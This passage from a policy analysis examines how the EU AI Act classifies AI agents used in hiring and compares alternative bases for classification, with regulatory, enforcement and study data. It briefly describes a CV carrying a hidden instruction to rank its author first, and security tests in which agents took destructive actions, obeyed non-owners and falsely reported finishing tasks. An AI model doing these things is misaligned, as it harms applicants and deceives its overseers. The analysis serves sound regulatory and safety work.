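For systems under the AI Office, the provider reports to the Office, which forwards the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. If an assistant discriminates against applicants in Spain and its vendor's representative is in Ireland, the Omnibus text requires the Office to inform the Irish authority but doesn't mention the Spanish one.

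The Commission also reviews every year whether to change the uses listed in Annex III. It published the first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, in May 2026. Many member states had seen no need for changes, and seven confirmed this in writing. They generally considered amendments premature because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and there were no guidelines. The relevant meetings took place in May and June 2025, about a year before the report came out.

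The yearly review could bring a newly discovered kind of use under the Act if that kind falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The European Commission's *Article 112* page lists a later deadline, 2 August 2028, for the first review of the areas themselves. But Annex III already covers ranking job applicants, so amending it would not help anyone find the employers that do this with an AI office assistant.

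### New York City's experience with self-declaration

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated employment decision tools, which use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The law applies to such a tool if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion.

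The employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, with penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

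Local Law 144 does not depend on a vendor's stated purpose, so it can cover a general assistant. But the department interpreted "substantially assist or replace" narrowly, so the law applies only if an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The law covers the assistant if a recruiter interviews the five people on its list without opening the other applications, but not if the recruiter treats the list as one of four equally important criteria. Outsiders cannot see how much weight a recruiter gives the list, and the employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

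In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice for candidates.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. If 20% of the 391 used a covered tool, about 78 should have published an audit and about 60 had not. If only 5% did, about 20 should have published one and nearly all had. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

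Nearly all the published audits reported ratios between groups' selection rates above 0.8, the threshold in the US four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may also explain this. An employer with a poor result can conclude that its tool is not covered and publish nothing, so the published audits may make the tools look fairer than they are.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls about hiring tools did not reach the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

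The number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of violations. Candidates are supposed to learn about a hiring tool from the employer's notice, so an employer that posts no notice also makes a complaint less likely. The two reviews are better evidence because they covered the same companies, and one found a single case while the other found 17. This suggests that a more careful search finds many more cases, even without new legal powers.

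Compliance may be better in the EU than in New York, because the EU's maximum fines are far higher and its main duties fall on providers, who know their products better than employers do. But a provider still makes the first decision about whether its own system is covered, and it saves money by deciding that it is not.

An external audit can also miss how an employer has chained its tools together. New York's rules allow an employer, in some circumstances, to rely on an audit that used data pooled from several employers. Such an audit might show that a ranking tool treats men and women equally when it receives complete data, but it would not reveal that the employer's own parser omits foreign degrees from applications before they reach the ranking tool.

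### Searching without a declaration

Researchers can send real employers matched test applications like those that Gao and colleagues gave to language models. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The method tests the whole hiring process, so it covers a pipeline even if the researchers do not know that one exists, but it does not show whether the parser, the assistant or a recruiter caused a difference in replies.

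Small differences at a single employer are also hard to detect. If one group gets replies to 25% of its applications and another to 22%, researchers would need about 3,100 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Few employers advertise enough jobs for researchers to send that many.

Testers could adapt the method to look for software instead of discrimination. They might send two applications that look identical on screen, but save one in a format that many parsers misread. A recruiter would treat them alike, so if the one in that format fails much more often, software probably read it first. Timing is another clue. Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, reported a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Neither clue identifies the office assistant, though. A simple rule that rejects anyone without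 a work permit would be just as fast.

**Records requests and procurement searches.** Freedom-of-information laws let people request documents from public bodies, which also publish notices of their larger purchases. These records can show that a city bought a CV ranker, but for the hiring pipeline they would show only licences for an office assistant and a document parser. It would be more useful to request the instructions given to personnel staff about using AI on applications, though this would miss habits that nobody wrote down. These laws generally don't cover private employers.

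An employer may advertise for someone to "automate candidate screening" with an AI assistant. Researchers can search thousands of job advertisements at little cost to learn which employers plan such systems, but the advertisements don't show whether the employers built them. The search would also miss a pipeline that three employees assembled in their spare time, because the employer never advertised for anyone to build it.

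Under Article 85, quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone with grounds to think that a company has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. Applicants can report a suspicious rejection, but they rarely know what caused it. Recruiters could describe how staff use the assistant's list, which no outside test can show, and the Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report infringements. In a pipeline, however, the employee who connected the parser may not know that a manager now asks for the five best names.

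Equality bodies can help with complaints about discrimination. Under the Omnibus, they can request documentation from the market surveillance authority, which can obtain it from the provider or deployer. But this power covers documentation created because of the AI Act. An employer that never realised it had a high-risk system will not have written any, so an equality body would have to use its powers under other laws.

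**Rights of access and explanation.** The GDPR entitles applicants to a copy of their personal data, whatever the status of the system that processed it. An applicant could therefore obtain a note of their rank or a summary that describes "limited leadership experience". If the employer made an automated decision, it must also explain the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way the person can understand, and that a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

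Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, but only for high-risk systems. Both rights depend on the employer finding the relevant data. The employer may search its applicant database and overlook the assistant's chat history, or a recruiter may have used a private account. Applicants also get only their own data, so many of them would have to combine the replies they receive to show that the assistant ranked women lower.

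The Commission analysed several incident databases for its review of Annex III. Public incident databases rely heavily on news reports, so they can show which kinds of harm recur and which products journalists have connected with them, but not how common a harm is. They are also poorly suited to a pipeline in which every product works as its manual describes, because a reporter would first have to discover the connection between the products.

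Some of these methods work better together. For example, an authority could search job advertisements for employers that may have automated their screening, then send test applications only to those. This approach would still miss employers whose staff improvise their own automated screening, which makes whistleblowers particularly valuable.

### What developers disclose about their agents

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, using public information and correspondence with developers. They recorded 45 facts about each agent, including its capabilities, safety testing and how it identifies itself to others. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30.

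Developers disclosed more about what their agents can do than about how safe they are. The details about capabilities could help an inspector, because a product page listing connections to mailboxes and applicant databases shows which pipelines are possible. But the Index describes products, and one employer may use a product for recruitment while another uses it to book meeting rooms.

For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. An applicant database might therefore record an agent's actions as those of the recruiter whose account it uses. The Index describes the agents as they were at the end of 2025, and developers have since changed many of them. An authority that needs reliable information should therefore ask the developer about the exact version the employer used.

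### What an inspector could establish in the hiring example

Suppose that in December 2028, in the year-long example, a rejected applicant obtains a copy of their data, finds a summary written by the assistant, and complains to the national authority. An inspector then visits the employer.

| What the inspector wants to know | Records to examine | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|
| When the assistant gained access to applications | Account settings and permissions | The employer connected the inbox in January |
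| What staff wanted from it | Chat history, saved prompts, instructions from managers | Two recruiters asked for assessments in July, and the head of personnel made recommendations standard in September |
| What it did | The assistant's tool-call log and the applicant database's history | It listed five people for each vacancy and began to reject others in November |
| Whether people reviewed the applications | Records of who opened which file | Staff stopped reading rejected applications in December |
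| What the vendor had allowed | The brochure, manual and terms in force in January | The vendor had clearly excluded hiring |

The September instruction is the most important document because, together with the vendor's exclusion, it makes the employer the likely provider of a high-risk system. The inspector can therefore ask for the conformity assessment, which the employer doesn't have. If the head of personnel had given the instruction only orally, the inspector would have to rely on staff interviews and on the same prompt appearing for every vacancy.

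The inspector would find it harder to establish whether the assistant treated applicants fairly. If the applications show the applicants' sex, the inspector could compare how often the assistant recommended men and women, but most European employers hold no data on ethnicity. The inspector could also run the stored applications through the assistant again, but if the vendor has changed the model since November, the new rankings would not prove how the old version ranked anyone.

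The May update is the step most likely to remain unexplained. The employer might still have summaries from April and June, and comparing them would show that the later ones contain judgements. To learn why, the inspector needs the vendor's version history and test results. If the vendor also makes the model, the inspector would probably have to request these through the AI Office. A request made in early January 2029 might not get a reply until early May, by which time a vendor that keeps logs for six months would have deleted those from before November. The inspector should therefore ask the AI Office at the start to order the vendor to keep its records.

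Recruiters who used AI through private accounts would be the hardest to investigate. The employer's records might show that they opened few applications and chose quickly, but not that they used AI.

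## Would another basis for classification work better?

The inspector in the hiring example can establish what the assistant did, but the employer's duties under the AI Act still depend on whether the employer gave it a hiring purpose. Some researchers instead classify agents by their actions, their technical properties, or an estimate of the harm they may cause. To supplement any of these approaches, an authority could move a system into a stricter class when evidence shows a consequential use, and a vendor could block the uses it excludes. Other laws already take more than the stated purpose into account, as with credit scores, but researchers have hardly tested these proposals for AI agents.

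### Listing what an agent does

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) want providers to list every external action an agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

For each tool, the provider then asks whether it processes personal data, whether it works with a connected product such as a smart meter, whether it publishes or moderates content on an online platform, and whether it operates in a regulated sector. Each "yes" points to a law, such as the GDPR for personal data or the Digital Services Act for platforms.

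The inventory is part of a sequence of twelve steps, numbered from 0.

| Step | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Decides whether the product is an AI system, and how many systems it contains |
| 1 | Finds out who made the underlying model and obtains its documentation |
| 2 | Classifies the system and records the reasons |
| 3 | Sets up quality management |
| 4 | Sets up risk management, including for fundamental rights |
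| 5 | Governs the data, including what the agent collects in use |
| 6 | Builds in logging, transparency and human oversight |
| 7 | Restricts the agent's access to tools and data |
| 8 | Checks whether the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on secure products, applies |
| 9 | Lists the agent's external actions and matches them to laws |
| 10 | Carries out the conformity assessment |
| 11 | Monitors the agent and reassesses it if its behaviour drifts |

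Smith's blog summary of the paper, also titled *AI Agents Under EU Law*, condenses the advice to "Inventory first, classify second", but the paper's twelve steps put classification at step 2 and the inventory at step 9. Smith's order makes more sense, because a vendor following the paper's steps would decide that its assistant was harmless before listing what the assistant could do.

In the hiring example, the vendor's product would fall into Nannini and colleagues' personal assistant category, which covers handling email, calendars and documents and normally carries only transparency duties. The employer's pipeline screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejections, which puts it in their recruitment category and makes it high-risk. An employer that completed the inventory would therefore probably notice that its three employees had built a high-risk system.

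But the inventory does not replace the purpose test. Nannini and colleagues accept that under the present Act, whether an agent is high-risk depends on the field it works in. If legislators made actions the legal test, they would have to define which actions count, and "reads documents and returns a list" describes both ranking applicants and comparing printers. The two tasks differ only in whom they affect, and the vendor of a general assistant doesn't know who those people are.

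### Can an agent that drifts comply?

Nannini and colleagues also conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They distinguish three kinds of change. An agent that chooses from a documented set of tools is behaving as its provider assessed. One that keeps training on new data after release may need a new assessment, unless the provider planned for those changes. The hardest case is an agent that develops new behavior, for example because its memory of earlier sessions gradually changes how it works.

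They argue that a provider who cannot detect such a change cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed, and so fails the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring. The reasoning is sound, but "currently" is too strong, since those requirements do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. The conclusion also covers only drift that nobody can trace. A provider can keep drift traceable by saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and comparing its behaviour with the original assessment. In the year-long hiring example, counting rejections would have revealed the change in November, when the assistant began to reject applicants.

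Testing every possible behaviour beforehand isn't realistic. An agent that can choose among ten tools at each of six steps has a million possible sequences of tool choices. Nannini and colleagues think the standards will require evidence that an agent's behaviour varies only within assessed limits, not that it is identical every time. They describe setting and monitoring those limits for agents with many tools as an unsolved engineering problem.

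### Scoring an agent's properties

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers companies a scoring system for their own agents. A user gives the agent 1, 2 or 3 points on each of twelve dimensions and separately selects one of five autonomy levels. The table shows the paper's scores for a typical decision-support system, which advises a person who makes the final decision.

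| Dimension | What earns 3 points | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 1 |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole organisation | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 1 |
| Action authority | Full power to execute transactions | 1 |
| System reach | Access to other domains or companies | 1 |
| Blast radius | Possible harm to the whole organisation or the public | 2 |
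| Persistence | Long-term memory | 1 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading effects | 1 |
| Control authority | Control over fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or especially valuable data | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | Inferences from combined data | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Many tools or external routes by which data can leave | 1 |

The total is 17 and the average is 1.42, but the system belongs in Tier 3, the highest, because one score of 3 is enough. An agent also reaches Tier 3 if it has the highest autonomy level, at which the user can only watch. Liu and colleagues designed this rule so that low scores cannot offset a serious risk.

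Under the published rules, the average score has no effect on the split between the two lower tiers, although it is said to separate them. Tier 1 requires a score of 1 on every dimension, so its average is always 1, and a single 2 puts an agent in Tier 2. Apart from the adjustments for autonomy, an agent's tier is its highest score.

The hiring assistant's tier could depend entirely on data sensitivity. If the employer treats CVs as regulated data, the assistant is in Tier 3. If it treats them as merely confidential and gives no other dimension a 3, the assistant is in Tier 2, along with a chatbot that answers questions about internal documents. None of the twelve dimensions covers whether the agent influences a decision about a person. The framework includes credit decisions in a separate checklist, but ticking that box changes the recommended controls, not the tier.

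Liu and colleagues admit that scoring is subjective, and one of their examples illustrates the problem. They describe transaction agents as able to execute payments but give them 1 point for action authority, the score for read-only or advisory systems. Giving them 3 points instead would move them from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

The framework is also weak on pipelines. A group of agents takes the highest tier of any member, so connecting several low-scoring agents, such as the parser and the scheduler, does not by itself raise the tier. Liu and colleagues recommend reassessing an agent when its tools or setting change, which might catch a harmful combination. They also plan to extend the framework to multi-agent systems.

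A simpler property test may suit the hiring example better. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority adopted a "rule of 2" in February 2026. Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take autonomous action that affects people. The rule began as a defence against hidden instructions, such as a line in a CV telling the assistant to rank its author first. By November the hiring assistant arguably does all three, because it reads strangers' CVs, handles their personal data and rejects applicants. The rule would not clearly apply in September, when the assistant only recommends candidates.

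### Estimating the risk

The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) examines whether anyone can calculate that risk when the harm is to a fundamental right.

The probability of harm depends first on whether one counts a single assessment or a year of them. Suppose each assessment has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly discarding a suitable applicant. If the employer receives 10,000 applications a year, the chance of at least one such error in that year exceeds 99.9%. Both figures are correct, and a provider that wants a low classification will prefer the per-assessment figure.

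Severity is even harder to measure, because rights have no common unit. An EU court once awarded €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data, but there is no comparable figure for harm to democracy. Gasiola and colleagues therefore suggest ranking harms by seriousness instead of giving them a monetary value.

Multiplying severity by probability, the obvious way to combine them, can hide rare disasters. A harm with severity 1,000 and a probability of one in a million scores 0.001, while a harm with severity 1 and a probability of one in 100 scores 0.01. A regulator with a threshold of 0.005 would address only the second.

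Gasiola and colleagues prefer to assess severity first and estimate probability only for serious harms. They think the Act already works roughly like this, because Annex III lists uses with severe consequences and the filter then exempts systems that pose little risk. They also weigh possible harm to people's rights against the system's legitimate purpose, and then weigh the remaining risk against the burden of regulation.

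Ranking applicants would be high-risk under this approach, because an unfair rejection can cost someone a job. But an assessor can weigh that harm only after learning that the assistant ranks applicants, so the approach does not help to find undeclared uses. It also needs data that a small integrator may not have. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a CV-scoring tool, whose wider social harm would be expensive for a small company to trace.

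Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose the method that produces the lowest risk class. A provider might collect no data on errors and then report that it had observed none. Even if an employer checks 100 randomly chosen assessments and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several methods, which would make the effect of choosing a method visible but cost more.

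### Changing the class when evidence appears

A system could first be classified by its documents, then moved to a stricter class when monitoring shows a consequential use. The Act already contains part of this idea. *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on changes to AI systems after release, notes that evidence of significant risk from post-market monitoring may help to identify a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues want providers to set thresholds for drift that automatically trigger a reassessment. Both measures apply to systems that are already high-risk, so extending the idea to other products would be the larger change.

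The choice of trigger greatly affects which systems change class and when. Suppose the hiring assistant changes class once recruiters have filled three vacancies without opening any application it left out. In the year-long example, this could not happen before December, when staff stop reading the rejected applications, whereas the purpose test makes the system high-risk in September. If the trigger were instead three recommended shortlists, the assistant would change class at about the same time as under the purpose test, but it would also do so where recruiters read every application themselves.

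The rule would also have to specify whether the employer may keep ranking applicants during the assessment. Suppose the assessment takes three months and the employer fills ten vacancies a month, with 200 applicants for each. If ranking continues, the unassessed system will affect 6,000 applications. Suspending only the ranking function would be safer, and staff could still use the assistant for letters. As under Article 25, the new class should apply only to this employer's version.

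Reclassifying systems when evidence shows they are used for hiring would give vendors another reason not to look for such uses, so the rule would also need to require them to check. Most flags from a broad search would be wrong, so a flag should lead to a question to the customer rather than an automatic change of class.

### Blocking the excluded uses

Nannini and colleagues advise vendors of general-purpose agents either to restrict high-risk uses in their contracts and software, or to design for the strictest class they can foresee. They say a general statement that a product is not for high-risk use is not enough if the product's tools make such use easy.

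They also reject written instructions to the model as a safeguard, because the model may ignore a prompt such as "do not delete files", or an attacker may override it. A real restriction is one the model cannot change. For example, an agent that summarises email should have permission to read the inbox but not to send or delete messages.

In the hiring example, the vendor could withhold permission to change an applicant's status or to send messages from the recruitment mailbox. This would have prevented the automatic rejections in November but not the shortlists in September, because ranking requires only reading and writing text, which an office assistant must be able to do. To stop the ranking, the vendor has to recognise such requests and refuse them, and it may miss some. A filter strict enough to block every comparison of CVs might also block an employee's request to compare two versions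 of their own CV.

The best evidence for permission limits comes from security research. Nannini and colleagues describe tests by Shapira and others of agents with email, persistent memory and direct access to a computer's command line. Some agents took destructive actions, obeyed people who did not own them, or reported finishing tasks they had not finished. These failures support controls outside the model, but the tests did not measure how well a vendor can block hiring uses. Nannini and colleagues say that suitable controls are not available off the shelf for platforms where customers can add any tool.

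### How the bases compare

The ratings below are judgements based on how each approach works, since nobody has measured them side by side.

| Basis | Harmful uses missed | Harmless uses burdened | Certainty before release | Cost to small integrators | Resistance to evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Undeclared uses and drift | Few, if the purpose is narrow | High for narrow products | Low, unless they become providers | Low, because wording is easy to change |
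| Actions | Those that look like routine office work | Some | High if the tools are fixed | Medium, for an inventory of each pipeline | Medium, because actions leave logs |
| Properties | Simple tools that judge people | Many | Medium, because scores vary | Low for scoring, higher for controls | Low if companies score themselves |
| Estimated risk | Harms that nobody measures | Few, if the estimates are good | Low | High | Low if companies choose the method |
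| Evidence of use | Those that occur before detection | Few, with careful review | Low | Medium, for logs and reviews | Medium, if someone has to look |
| Technical limits | Those that get round the block | Some that resemble excluded uses | High | Low, because the vendor builds them | Medium |

Suppose 1,000 employers buy the assistant and 50 use it to rank applicants. Because all 1,000 have the same product and brochure, neither the vendor's stated purpose nor a score for the product's properties can distinguish the 50 from the other 950. An inventory of each employer's pipeline or evidence of use could, but someone has to compile the inventory or examine the logs.

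Companies can try to avoid classification on any basis. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that they learn to design products around legal categories, and that splitting up or renaming a high-risk system may not make it much safer. How much the product changes depends on the basis. A vendor can rewrite its brochure to escape the purpose test without changing the product, while a company that removes an agent's long-term memory to lower its ARC score gives up a capability that may have been dangerous, though the agent's rankings may be no fairer.

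### The defence of the present rule

Defenders of the purpose test can argue that it already follows actual use, because Article 25 covers customers who give a product a high-risk purpose, and providers must monitor high-risk systems and reassess them after major changes. *Update Opacity* gives a move from supporting decisions to making them automatically as an example of a changed purpose that requires a new assessment.

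This defence is convincing when a company knowingly turns an assistant into a hiring tool. The purpose test also gives authorities more room than its name suggests. Gardhouse and colleagues otherwise criticise the Act for treating AI systems as fixed objects, but they say it is unsettled whether an authority may look beyond a provider's description to how people use an agent. They welcome the clarity of the European Commission's draft guidelines on general-purpose systems.

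The defence is weaker when nobody realises that the purpose has changed, but changing the legal test would not by itself solve this. An employer that does not know it has built a hiring pipeline will not complete an inventory or estimate the risk either. A duty to look for such uses would help, and legislators could add one while keeping the purpose test.

### Which claims have been tested?

The purpose test has the most direct evidence. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. The employees classified AI systems using an online questionnaire based on the Act. In the first round, researchers watched 11 people classify real projects. Participants were more confident when a system had a clear purpose, and often struggled when it had many functions or was unfinished. Of the ten who later answered a survey,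 half felt confident using the questionnaire alone.

In the second round, 67 people worked alone, and 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them mentioned the question about other EU product laws. Schnitzer and colleagues think working alone resembles conditions in small companies, which often lack experts. The study measured confidence and difficulty but not how often people chose the right class.

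*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested whether software can classify fictional AI systems from descriptions that included their intended use. For high-risk systems, the software scored 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. This suggests that the purpose test is fairly predictable when someone states the purpose honestly, but it doesn't show what happens when the stated purpose is vague or out of date.

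The alternatives have less support. Nannini and colleagues based their twelve steps on legal texts and draft standards, not on a trial with providers. Liu and colleagues scored typical agents, not specific real systems, and Gasiola and colleagues make a theoretical argument. Nannini and colleagues cite an experimental study by Rath that measured drift in groups of agents, but it did not test whether changing the legal class would protect anyone.

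A useful trial would give several teams the same 50 pipelines, some with undeclared hiring or credit uses, and have each team classify them on a different basis. Researchers could then count the harmful uses each team missed, the harmless ones it put in the top risk class, and the hours it needed.
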